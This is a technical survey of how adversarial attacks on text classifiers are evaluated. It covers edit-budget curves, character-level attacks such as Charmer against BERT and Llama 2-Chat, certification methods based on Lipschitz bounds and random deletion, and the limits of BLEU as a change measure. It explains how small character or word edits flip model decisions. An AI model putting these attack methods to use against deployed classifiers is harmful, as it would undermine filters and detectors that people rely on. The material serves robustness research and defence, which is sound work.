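Their data also show how a budget curve differs from a plot of success rate against attack strength. In one version of the task, the edited text must also get past a test for signs of tampering. With word edits chosen using the detector's scores, the success rate rose from 4.5% at the weakest setting to 32.4% at the middle one, then fell to 0.6% at the strongest, because the tampering test caught the heavy editing. The budget curve can't fall, since a text that flipped at a small distortion still counts as flipped at a larger one. It levels off near 40%, higher than the success rate at any single strength, because different texts flip at different strengths. The curve therefore describes an attacker who uses the best strength for each text, which a real attacker may not know.

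### Why the curve is a lower bound

Let $d_i^*$ be the true smallest distance at which any permitted edit flips text $i$. An attack can find that edit or miss it, but it can't find a smaller one. So $d_i \geq d_i^*$ for every text, and the attack's curve can't be above the worst-case curve $F^*(b)$ at any budget. A better search can close the gap. (A certificate, which proves that no edit within a budget flips a text, limits the worst case from the other side.)

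When the budget is very small, an attack can sometimes try every edit the budget allows. A single edit to a text of $n$ characters either replaces or deletes one of the $n$ characters or inserts a new one into one of the $n + 1$ gaps, so there are $2n + 1$ possible positions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count an average of 214 positions in SST-2 texts. With an alphabet of 60 characters, such a text has at most about 13,000 possible single edits. A second edit raises the number to around 170 million.

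Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted single edit until one flipped the decision. For two edits, they kept the single edit that had reduced the model's confidence most and tried every permitted edit to the remaining words. They note that because this search is greedy, the robustness they measured is an upper bound on the true robustness. Their one-edit flip rate is therefore exact for the edits they allowed, but their two-edit flip rate may be too low.

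Reading the curve off a single run with a generous budget can further lower the measured flip rate at smaller budgets. As with filtering finished texts, the attack may have stopped at an edit of 12% when one of 5% would have worked. The evaluator can repeat the attack with tighter limits and keep the smallest successful edit for each text. This isn't necessary for Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. It makes one character edit at a time and its choices don't depend on the final limit, so a run with a limit of ten edits also contains the results for every lower limit.

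### One or two characters

Pruthi and colleagues (2019) attacked BERT classifiers. Their attack could swap, delete or add letters inside a word, or replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, but it couldn't change first and last letters, very common words or words of fewer than four letters. On sentiment classification, one edit reduced accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, so it flipped 49% of the correctly classified texts. With swaps alone, accuracy fell only to 64.1%.

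On MRPC, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 89% to 60% after one edit and to 31% after two. If examples the classifier got wrong before the attack count as $d_i = 0$, the budget curve for MRPC is 11% at zero edits, 40% at one and 69% at two.

Charmer can edit any position and use any character that occurs in the data set, including spaces. At each step, it tests every position by putting a space there and keeps the 20 positions where this brings the classifier closest to changing its decision. It then tries every character in those positions and makes the best edit. It repeats this until the decision flips or it reaches the limit, which is 10 edits for most data sets and 20 for AG News because the texts are longer.

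Against a BERT sentiment classifier with 92.4% accuracy, Charmer flipped 64.0% of the texts with one character edit and all of them within ten. The average edit distance was 1.47, so the texts that didn't flip at the first edit needed about 2.3 edits on average. The flip rate therefore gets most of the way to 100% within the first few edits.

The two papers allowed different edits on different copies of BERT, so the difference between 49% and 64% at one edit doesn't measure progress in attacks between 2019 and 2024. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested how much the permitted edits matter by rerunning Charmer under five restrictions from earlier work: no second edit to the same word, no change to a first letter, no change to a last letter, no edits to words of fewer than four characters, and only lower-case English letters.

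| Victim model | Flip rate, no restrictions | Flip rate, all five restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 100% | 96.7% |
| BERT behind a spelling corrector | 100% | 70.3% |
| BERT with a robust encoding, which treats similar spellings alike | 100% | 1.0% |

Lifting only the restriction to lower-case letters raised the flip rate for the robust encoding from 1.0% to 98.1%. Someone who saw only the restricted result would think the defence had nearly solved the problem. An edit budget therefore has to specify which edits are permitted as well as how many.

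Larger models were also vulnerable to changes of a few characters. A faster and weaker version of Charmer flipped 95.5% of sentiment decisions by the 2023 language model Llama 2-Chat 7B, with an average edit distance of 2.55.

### When two curves cross

Suppose attack A flips 30% of texts at a 5% budget and 45% at a 20% budget, and attack B flips 15% and 80%.

| Edit budget | Attack A | Attack B |
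|---|---|---|
| 5% of words | 30% | 15% |
| 20% of words | 45% | 80% |

A paper that sets the limit at 5% will correctly report that A is twice as strong as B, while one that sets it at 20% will correctly report that B is far ahead. If the curves are straight between these points, they cross at 9.5%, so a paper with a 10% limit would find almost no difference.

Attack A might be good at finding the one word that matters most, while attack B is good at combining many small changes. An attacker who has to stay inconspicuous would choose A, but B is better if larger edits are acceptable, so no single budget can rank them for both purposes.

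Flip rates are even harder to compare when each attack runs under its own limit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the competing attacks with their default settings. On AG News, TextFooler flipped 79.0% of BERT's decisions with an average distance of 53 characters, while Charmer flipped 98.5% with an average of 3.7 characters and a limit of 20. Many of TextFooler's flips would exceed 20 characters, so its flip rate at Charmer's limit would be lower than 79.0%. But a character limit disadvantages any attack that replaces whole words, and a word limit would suit TextFooler better.

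### Averages over successful attacks

Many papers report a flip rate and the average size of the successful edits, but this average can make a stronger attack look worse.

In a hypothetical test on 100 texts, attack A flips 40 easy ones, changing 4% of the words in each. Attack B flips the same 40 by changing 3% of the words, and also flips 40 harder ones by changing 12%. B needed smaller edits on every text that both attacks flipped, but its average edit is larger (7.5%, compared with 4% for A) only because it also succeeded on texts where A failed.

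Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that on RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the fast version of Charmer flipped 89.6% of BERT's decisions with an average edit distance of 1.36. The full version flipped 97.0% with an average of 1.55. The researchers explain in a footnote that the fast version has the lower average because it fails on hard examples, which need more edits. This is plausible, because if both versions needed the same number of edits on the texts that the fast one flipped, the additional flips would need to average only 3.8 characters to account for the difference.

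The same paper's results are more extreme for QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. The attack of Pruthi and colleagues had a lower average distance than Charmer (1.57 against 1.94), but it flipped only 17.7% of the texts, while Charmer flipped 97.7%.

One remedy is to compare the averages only on texts that both attacks flipped. In the invented example, this gives 3% for B and 4% for A, but it ignores B's other 40 successes. Another is to compare the budgets at the same flip rate. To flip 40% of texts, B needs a budget of 3% and A needs 4%. A third is to plot both curves in full, which compares the attacks at every budget. B's curve is never below A's, and it is higher between 3% and 4% and from 12% upwards.

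If a single number is necessary, failures can count as the largest budget in the comparison, $b_{\max}$. The average is then the area above the curve:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(d_i, b_{\max}) = \int_0^{b_{\max}} \bigl(1 - F(b)\bigr)\, db.$$

With $b_{\max} = 20\%$, A scores 13.6% and B scores 10%, so B correctly ranks ahead of A. But the scores depend on $b_{\max}$, and when two curves cross, changing it can change which attack ranks first.

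### How papers from 2026 set their limits

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses several other classifiers to prepare edited texts, then sends up to ten of them to the victim model. Its edit budget limits the distance between the original and edited texts to $\epsilon = 0.15$. The paper describes this distance only as a measure of the perturbation between two texts, but it is probably the perturbation rate, since every edit replaces a word with a synonym.

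The attack first exceeds this budget, replacing words until the distance reaches a looser limit, $\eta = 0.20$. It then restores original words one at a time, each time choosing the one that weakens the attack least, until the distance is back within 0.15. Liu and colleagues do this because they don't trust the initial ranking of words by importance.

They report how the flip rate against BERT changes with $\eta$:

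| Provisional limit $\eta$ | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 50.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.200 | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| 0.225 | 59.6% | 94.2% |

The finished texts have to meet the limit of 0.15 in every row of this table, even though the paper calls $\eta$ the "perturbation budget" when it discusses these results. (The column headed "Budget" in its main results counts queries.) The rows are therefore three estimates of the same point on the budget curve, $F(0.15)$, and they differ because some searches were more thorough than others. On AG News, the first row is at least 9.4 percentage points below the worst case for that budget, because the search in the third row flipped that many more texts. The table doesn't show what the flip rate would be if $\epsilon$ itself were 0.10 or 0.20.

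PivotAttack has a limit that moves during the attack. Liang and colleagues set the largest permitted perturbation rate to

$$h = \min\left(h_{\max},\ h_{\text{base}} + \frac{B_{\text{rm}}}{L}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{rm}}$ is the number of queries left and $L$ is the number of words. With $h_{\text{base}} = 0.1$ and 20 queries left, the second term allows changes to 25% of a 133-word review. For an 18-word sentence it comes to more than 100%, so only $h_{\max}$ restricts the attack. The implementation details give the base of 0.1 but no value for $h_{\max}$, which leaves the real edit budget for short texts unknown.

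Liang and colleagues also ran the attack with the limit fixed at 10%, using an LSTM as the victim model. The flip rate fell from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp. The stricter limit is a likely explanation for the drop on MR. The average sentence there has 18 words, so changing two words would alter 11% of it and exceed the limit. The average perturbation rate on MR also fell, from 5.1% to 4.8%.

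The Yelp result is harder to explain this way. The average perturbation rate was 1.4% with either limit. If that average covers only successful attacks, as is usual, the perturbation rates of the 16.8 flips per 100 texts sum to about 23.5 percentage points. If each of the 2.4 additional flips had changed over 10% of the words, their rates would sum to more than 24 points, even before counting the other 14.4 flips. Most of the additional flips must therefore have been within the 10% limit, and the difference may come from random variation between runs.

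## What can be proved about all edits within a budget

An attack can miss edits that would flip the decision, so its flip rate is only a lower bound on the worst case. A certificate proves that no edit within a stated budget can flip the decision on a given text, so the share of texts without a certificate is an upper bound.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 texts correctly. With a budget of two character edits, an attack flips 350 of them, and a certification method proves that another 400 can't be flipped. Nobody knows about the remaining 250. The worst-case flip rate is at least 35%, and at most 60%. If $c(b)$ is the share of correctly classified texts with a certificate at budget $b$, then

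$$F(b) \le F^*(b) \le 1 - c(b),$$

where $F$ is the attack's budget curve and $F^*$ the worst case. A better attack raises the left side and a better proof lowers the right. Both sides have to refer to the same model, the same texts and the same permitted edits, counted in the same unit.

Papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of all test texts that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Dividing it by the accuracy on unedited texts gives $c(b)$.

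### Checking every edit

When the budget is very small, the evaluator can check every allowed variant of a text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, did this for small networks that read text character by character. A single edit gives up to 33,742 variants of an SST-2 sentence and up to 85,686 of an AG News item. Checking them all took 2 to 4 seconds per sentence and 15 to 29 seconds per news item. The long articles in a fake news data set took at least 16 minutes each. With two edits, the experiment ran out of time on all four data sets.

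Exhaustive checking finds the exact worst case, so it also shows how close an attack comes to it. The researchers ran Charmer, the character attack from the previous section, on the same networks. In twelve comparisons at one edit, accuracy under Charmer was at most 0.17 percentage points above the exact worst-case accuracy.

### Bounds from inside the network

Interval bound propagation avoids running every variant through the whole network. For each number that enters a layer, it takes the lowest and highest value that any permitted edit could produce, $l$ and $u$, and computes the range of possible outputs. For a layer that computes $Wx + b$, the lower end is

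$$W^+ l + W^- u + b,$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and negative weights. The ranges pass from layer to layer up to the final scores. If the correct label is still ahead in the worst combination, the text is certified.

The worst combination of input values may not correspond to any text. For example, if the output is $2x_1 - 3x_2$, where $x_1$ is between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is between 1 and 2, the method gives a range from −6 to −1. But if the permitted edits always put both inputs at their minimum or both at their maximum, the only possible outputs are −3 and −4.

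Character edits make this much worse, because any character may change. The range at each position has to cover the whole alphabet, so together the ranges include every text of the same length. The method also can't handle insertions or deletions, because it assumes a fixed length. One workaround restricts the edits to short lists of synonyms. Another runs every variant through the early layers and forms ranges only after the network has pooled the positions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended the second workaround to insertions and deletions. Their version took slightly longer than exhaustive checking and certified fewer texts. On one set of AG News networks, it certified 29.1% of the texts, while the exact figure was 62.1%.

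Their own method uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $G$ such that one edit can never change the correct label's lead over another label by more than $G$. If the lead is $g$, the text is safe for

$$\left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, and the smallest value over all wrong labels is the certified radius. With a lead of 2.5 and a constant of 1, that is two edits.

$G$ is the product of bounds on how much each layer can amplify an edit. The first factor is the largest change that one edit can make to the sequence of character vectors. The next is a sum over the positions in a convolutional filter, since one character affects several neighbouring outputs. The last comes from the difference between two labels' weights.

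The product is usually far too loose a bound. For ordinarily trained networks on SST-2, $G$ was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how vector lengths were measured, and the method certified nothing. To fix this, the method was also tried on networks trained with every layer divided by its own bound, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. In a validation test on SST-2, this lowered accuracy from between 86% and 89% to between 63% and 67%. By comparison, a classifier that always gives the same answer gets 55.7%.

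For each data set, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at two edits. The flip rates are calculated from the published accuracies, which are averages over three trained networks.

| Data set | Accuracy before the attack | Certified accuracy, 1 edit | Certified accuracy, 2 edits | Worst-case flip rate, 1 edit (exact) | Worst-case flip rate, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
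| AG News | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 17.0% | 37.9% to 81.4% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 35.1% | 62.5% to 97.4% |
| IMDB | 69.6% | 28.7% | 6.8% | 12.3% | 25.0% to 90.2% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 6.1% | 19.1% to 23.1% |

For AG News, the Lipschitz certificates alone bound the one-edit worst case at 48.1%. The true value is 17.0%, and the Charmer attack reached 16.8%, so nearly all of the gap between attack and certificate at one edit exists because the certified bound is loose. The same is probably true at two edits, but confirming this would require an exhaustive check.

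Fake-News is the only data set with a narrow bracket. The attack and certificate results differ by two articles in a sample of only 50. On a sample of 1,000 articles, certified accuracy was 88.9% at one edit, 24.1% at five and 4.3% at ten.

The Lipschitz method takes about a hundredth of a second or less per text, but it covers only convolutional networks, and adding layers lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to extending it to transformers, the design behind BERT and current language models. First, a transformer's Lipschitz constant has no upper limit. Second, transformers usually read text in multi-character tokens, so one edited character can change how the software splits the text. Third, transformers that read single characters avoid this problem but perform poorly on classification tasks.

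### Random deletion and a majority vote

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certify a different kind of classifier, which they build around an existing one:

1. Delete each element of the text at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and classify what is left.
2. Repeat this many times. The most common label is the decision.
3. Take a fresh set of random deletions and compute a lower confidence bound $\mu$ on that label's share of the vote.
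4. Calculate the certified radius from $\mu$ and $p_{\text{del}}$, or abstain if $\mu$ is too low.

Random deletions alone can protect against insertions and substitutions. Suppose two texts differ in $r$ substituted words. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, a random deletion removes all of the differing words. What remains is then equally likely to have come from either text, so the underlying classifier can't treat them differently. The vote share can therefore fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. Extra words in the longer of two texts can be deleted in the same way, and the proof shows that substitutions are the worst case.

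With two labels, the decision stands if the label keeps at least half of the vote:

$$\mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^r \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

At a deletion rate of 90%, a vote share of 80% certifies three edits, and a unanimous vote certifies only six. To certify more than six, the evaluator has to delete more of the text.

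The 2023 paper reached this ceiling when it applied the method to malware detection, where the elements are the bytes of a program file. On one data set, the median certified radius was 6, 13, 22 and 68 bytes at deletion rates of 90%, 95%, 97% and 99%. These are the maximum values the formula allows at those rates, so the deletion rate set the limit for at least half of the files.

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy was 91% for a budget of 128 bytes, while accuracy on unedited files fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Certification took on the order of a thousand runs of the classifier per file, whereas exhaustive checking would take more than $10^{308}$. The certified edits covered only a tiny part of a program. The median radius was 137 bytes, and the median radius relative to file size was about 0.06%. Raising the deletion rate to 99.9% increased the median radius to 688 bytes but lowered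 accuracy to 83.7%.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, adapted the method to text and to more than two labels. With several labels, the winner can hold less than half of the vote, so the radius depends on its lead over the runner-up:

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}} \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mu_1$ is a lower bound on the winner's share and $\mu_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. If these are 60% and 10%, a deletion rate of 90% certifies two words. The two-label formula would certify one.

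The classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, fine-tuned on texts with words deleted. For each text, the decision required 1,000 copies with words deleted at random, and the certificate required 4,000.

| Data set | Average length in words | Accuracy, ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy, majority vote | Deletion rate | Median certified radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 80% | 2 |
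| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 90% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 90% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 90% | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 95% | 8 |

Deleting 80% of the words in a news item or 90% in a spam email does little harm to accuracy, but deletions from film reviews do more. The median certified radii are between 0.9% and 5.3% of the average text's length, while the attacks in the previous section were limited to 10% or 15% of the words. For the typical text, these certificates therefore can't help bracket the flip rate at those limits.

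A fixed deletion rate suits some texts better than others, because long texts can lose a larger share of their words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the rate with text length. Compared with fixed-rate methods, this raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

The paper also reports that the median number of texts a certificate covers increased by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only roughly four or five more words, because each additional word multiplied the number by between two million and twenty million in the CERT-ED results.

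(A deployed system sees only the edited text. This is less of a problem than it seems because Levenshtein distance is the same in both directions, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) spells out. If the system certifies the text it received for three edits, and the unknown original is within three edits, both get the same label. For an attacker who can only insert words, the certificate has to cover deletions, since those lead back to the original.)

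### Which model and which edits the proof covers

A deletion certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying classifier. If an attack flips 35% of an ordinary RoBERTa's decisions and 40% of the texts are certified for the voting version, the two figures can't be combined into lower and upper bounds on either model's worst-case flip rate. Getting both bounds for the vote requires running the attack against it as well.

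Running attacks against the vote can be hard, because each query requires many runs of the classifier. The CERT-ED experiments reduced the vote to 100 random deletions during attacks and counted an attack as failed after ten minutes. On SatNews, every run of an attack called Clare timed out, so accuracy after the attack was 93.2%, the same as before. That figure doesn't measure robustness, whereas a certificate doesn't depend on whether an attack had enough time.

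These certificates are also statistical. At CERT-ED's 95% confidence level, the guarantee allows an average of up to 50 wrong certificates per 1,000. The real number is probably lower because the bounds are conservative, but the upper limit on the flip rate isn't strictly proved. Exhaustive checks and Lipschitz certificates don't have this weakness.

A certificate can cover edits that change a sentence's meaning. The *RS-Del* paper gives the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. A sentiment classifier with a one-word certificate for the first sentence must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that labels both sentences correctly changes its label, which counts as a flip. For sentences where a single word decides the sentiment, a perfect classifier therefore has a worst-case flip rate of 100% at a budget of one word. Huang and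 colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to single words may explain why film reviews lost the most accuracy.

An edit-distance budget also leaves out many edits that keep the meaning. A two-character certificate doesn't cover replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless", and an eight-word certificate doesn't cover a paraphrase of a whole paragraph. Within the budget, a certificate covers both fluent edits and gibberish. Its upper bound therefore still holds for an attacker who has to write natural sentences, but the true worst case for that attacker may be much lower.

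### A no-flip condition for paraphrases

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, set a budget for change in meaning instead. They consider two models that each turn a text into a vector. The proxy model measures how far a paraphrase differs in meaning from the original, and the victim model classifies the text. An attacker looks for a paraphrase that changes the proxy's vector very little but the victim's a lot.

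Texts are discrete, so they replace paraphrasing with a small continuous step $u$ away from the original. To leading order, this step moves the proxy's vector by a squared distance of $u^\top B u$ and the victim's by $u^\top A u$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ come from the derivatives of the two models. The largest possible ratio is

$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \ne 0} \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}.$$

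Within a proxy budget of $\eta$, the victim's vector can therefore move by at most $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$. If it starts at a distance $\gamma$ from the decision boundary, no flip is possible in this linear model when

$$\gamma > \eta \sqrt{\lambda^*}.$$

With $\lambda^* = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, a budget of 0.2 is safe because the vector moves by at most 0.4, which is less than $\gamma$. The guarantee does not cover a budget of 0.4, because the bound on the movement is then 0.8.

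The formula keeps only the leading terms for very small steps, but real paraphrases jump from one wording to another. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say they don't claim that paraphrases form a smooth surface. The condition also relies on the proxy to measure how much the meaning changes. If some direction moves the victim's vector but not the proxy's, $\lambda^*$ is infinite and the condition cannot hold.

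They also compare the linear model with a search through a finite list of generated paraphrases. One paraphrase that flips the decision proves that it can be flipped, but a search that finds none is informative only if the list covers the neighbourhood of the original densely enough. Without that coverage, a text that only satisfies the linear condition belongs with the 250 undecided texts in the opening example, not the 400 certified ones.

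## BLEU as a limit on change, and why it does not measure fluency

Some evaluators use BLEU instead of an edit distance to limit how much an attack can change a text. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the score to grade machine translations against human translations. It measures how many short word sequences a candidate text shares with a reference text. For text attacks, the edited text $x'$ is the candidate and the original $x$ is the only reference.

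An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, BLEU uses the share of the edited text's n-grams that also occur in the original:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\bigl(\text{count of } g \text{ in } x',\ \text{count of } g \text{ in } x\bigr)}{\sum_{g} \text{count of } g \text{ in } x'}$$

The minimum is the "clipping" in the usual description of BLEU. If the original contains "good" once and the edited text repeats it five times, only one of the five counts as a match. The full score is

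$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r, \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the number of words in the edited text and $r$ the number in the original. The factor BP, the brevity penalty, stops a text from scoring well by keeping only a few words that are sure to match. There is no penalty for extra length because, as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, point out, extra words already lower the n-gram shares. The four shares enter through a geometric mean, so if any of them is zero, the whole score is zero.

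### A worked sentence

"Overall this film was certainly worth seeing with my kids" has 10 different words, 9 consecutive pairs, 8 triples and 7 sequences of four. Replacing "certainly", the fifth word, breaks every sequence that contains it, which leaves 9 single words, 7 pairs, 5 triples and 3 sequences of four. The BLEU score is $(9/10 \times 7/9 \times 5/8 \times 3/7)^{1/4} = 0.66$.

| Edit | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
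|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "certainly" to "definitely" | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 0.66 |
| "certainly" to "certanly" | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 0.66 |
| "certainly" to "teapot" | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 0.66 |
| "Overall" to "Altogether" | 9/10 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 0.88 |
| "film" to "movie" and "seeing" to "watching" | 8/10 | 5/9 | 2/8 | 0/7 | 0 |
| "not" inserted after "certainly" | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 0.70 |

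Replacing a word with a synonym, a one-letter typo or a nonsense word gives the same BLEU score, because BLEU only counts exact matches. The score also depends on the word's position. The first word belongs to only one sequence of each length, so replacing it lowers the score much less than replacing a word in the middle. In a ten-word sentence, synonyms at positions 3 and 7 leave no run of four original words, so BLEU without smoothing drops to 0, the same score as for an unrelated sentence.

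In the last row, inserting "not" reverses the reviewer's verdict but scores higher than the synonym. An insertion breaks only the word sequences that span the insertion point (here, three sequences of four words), while a replacement breaks every sequence that contains the replaced word (here, four). A minimum BLEU of 0.70, set to protect meaning, would therefore accept "certainly not worth seeing" and reject "definitely worth seeing".

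The cost of an edit also depends on the length of the text. If a text has $W$ different words and the attack replaces one that has at least three words on either side, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{(W-5)(W-7)}{W(W-2)}\right)^{1/4}.$$

This gives a BLEU of 0.66 for a ten-word text, 0.86 for twenty words and 0.97 for a hundred. BLEU also depends on how close together the edits are. Replacing ten consecutive words in the middle of a 100-word review gives 0.88, but replacing ten scattered words gives 0.74, even though the word distance is 10 in both cases.

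### What a BLEU score has to come with

A score of 0 is harsh for a change of two synonyms, so most software can adjust it, which is called smoothing. The widely used program sacreBLEU applies exponential smoothing, which counts the first missing match as half a match. That makes the last share 1/14 instead of 0/7, and the sentence about the movie scores 0.30. Another method adds one to the matches and the totals for pairs and longer sequences, which gives 0.38. The same two texts can therefore have a BLEU of 0, 0.30 or 0.38, depending on the smoothing. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares several such methods.

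Tokenisation, the step that splits a text into words, also affects the score. If the sentence ends with a full stop and the tokeniser leaves it attached to "kids", there are still ten words and the "definitely" edit scores 0.66. If the tokeniser counts the full stop as a separate word, there are eleven and the same edit scores 0.70.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one translation system under several common settings. On the 0 to 100 scale that translation papers use, the results differed by about 1 point on average and by up to 1.8. The handling of capital letters made the biggest difference, and many papers don't report it. Differences can be much larger on unusual text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example in which words standing for signs are written in forms such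 as "HAMBURG1*". The same pair of texts scores 25.61 BLEU with sacreBLEU's default tokeniser and 10.18 without it, because the default splits off each asterisk as a separate word and the asterisks then match each other. Attacks that put symbols inside words deliberately create this kind of text.

Post also tested replacing rare words with a shared placeholder before scoring, which raised the English to Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. The same mistake is easy to make when evaluating attacks, because many older victim models replace rare words this way when they process text. If an evaluator computes BLEU on the victim model's version of the texts, swapping one rare word for another would count as no edit.

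The evaluator must also say how the score combines many texts. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for a whole collection. They add up the matches over all sentences first and then divide, so long texts count for more. Take the "Altogether" edit (0.88) and the "movie" edit (0) as a collection of two. The average of their separate scores is 0.44, while the pooled score is 0.62. A pooled score can't serve as a limit on individual edits, because it doesn't show which texts fall below the minimum. But scoring individual texts makes zero counts common, and smoothing then matters much more. (Post notes that zero counts are rare in translation research, where the score is pooled.)

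BLEU is not symmetric. If the evaluator swaps the candidate and reference by mistake, the example with the inserted "not" scores 0.71 instead of 0.70. This difference is small, but it grows when an attack adds or removes many words.

SacreBLEU prints a line that records most of these settings, including case, smoothing, tokenisation and version number. Researchers can copy that line into an attack paper and state whether they scored texts separately and whether they included failed attacks.

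### Overlap and fluency

The belief that BLEU measures fluency comes from machine translation. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, wrote that single-word matches reflect whether the content is right and longer matches reflect fluency, provided that the reference translations are themselves fluent and faithful. He also pointed out that a translation that shares no words with the references scores 0, however fluent it is.

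For French to English, BLEU had a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings of fluency, but this was across only six translation systems, one of them a human translator. Each data point was a whole system, scored over 100 documents. A system that often produces the same four-word sequences as a professional translator probably writes decent English in general.

This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks. An edited text shares long sequences with the original because the attack left those words alone, so they are still fluent. Any harm to fluency occurs at the changed words and where they join the rest, and BLEU counts a mismatch there whether or not the new word fits. This is why "teapot" and "definitely" get the same score in the table.

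Guo and colleagues also showed that, in practice, keeping an edited text similar to the original does not ensure that it is fluent. They attacked AG News classifiers with and without the fluency term in their objective, keeping all other settings the same, including the similarity term. Without the fluency term, the edited texts tended to contain nonsense words.

Several other measures are in use, and they measure different things.

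**chrF** is another overlap score, but it compares sequences of characters. It combines precision, the share of the edited text's character sequences that occur in the original, with recall, the share of the original's sequences that survive. The usual version gives recall more weight:

$$\text{chrF2} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R},$$

where $P$ and $R$ are averages over sequences of one to six characters. For the sentence above, the typo "certanly" scores 0.93 and the synonym "definitely" 0.80. Unlike BLEU, chrF can therefore tell a typo from a new word. Inserting "not" also scores 0.93, so it is no better than BLEU at noticing that the meaning has reversed.

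Perplexity needs no original. It measures how badly a language model predicts each word from the words before it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Bigr),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. A nonsense word raises it and a well-chosen synonym barely does. But a rare word or a typo can also raise it sharply when a person would hardly notice, and the result depends on the language model. Because some originals are badly written to begin with, *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors of machine-written text, looks at the change in perplexity rather than its level.

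Acceptability scores also start from the probability that a language model gives to a sentence, but normalise it so that, for instance, long sentences don't score worse merely because they are long. Grammar-error counts use a checking program instead. *LBA* (2026) reports the increase in errors over the original, so mistakes already in the original don't count against the attack. A grammar checker and a language model would probably both accept "certainly not worth seeing", because it is fluent, even though it means the opposite of the original.

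### How well the scores match people's judgements of meaning

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, tested how well overlap scores agree with human judgement on text edited by an attack. They attacked a French to English translation system and collected 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences. In a third of the pairs, the attack could use any replacement word. In another third, it could only use one of the original word's ten nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, and in the last third, it could only scramble letters inside words. Each group had equal numbers of sentences with one, two and three changed words.

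Two French speakers rated each pair from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (same meaning and both well formed), and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how well three scores correlate with these ratings. METEOR is a translation score that also counts shared word stems, synonyms and paraphrases as matches.

| Sentence pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
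| All 900 | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| Any replacement word | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| Neighbouring word vectors | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

BLEU's correlation of 0.415 means that it accounts for about 17% of the variation in the ratings, while chrF accounts for about 34%. The correlation of 0.99 from translation research is higher largely because it compared averages for six systems of very different quality, which are easy to put in order, whereas an attack evaluation with a minimum BLEU has to accept or reject individual sentences.

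Michel and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for sentences with one, two and three changed words, and chrF had the higher correlation each time (0.486, 0.588 and 0.560, against 0.351, 0.403 and 0.334 for BLEU). This suggests that chrF's advantage isn't due only to its sensitivity to the number of changed words. However, these groups are smaller, and not all of the differences are statistically significant.

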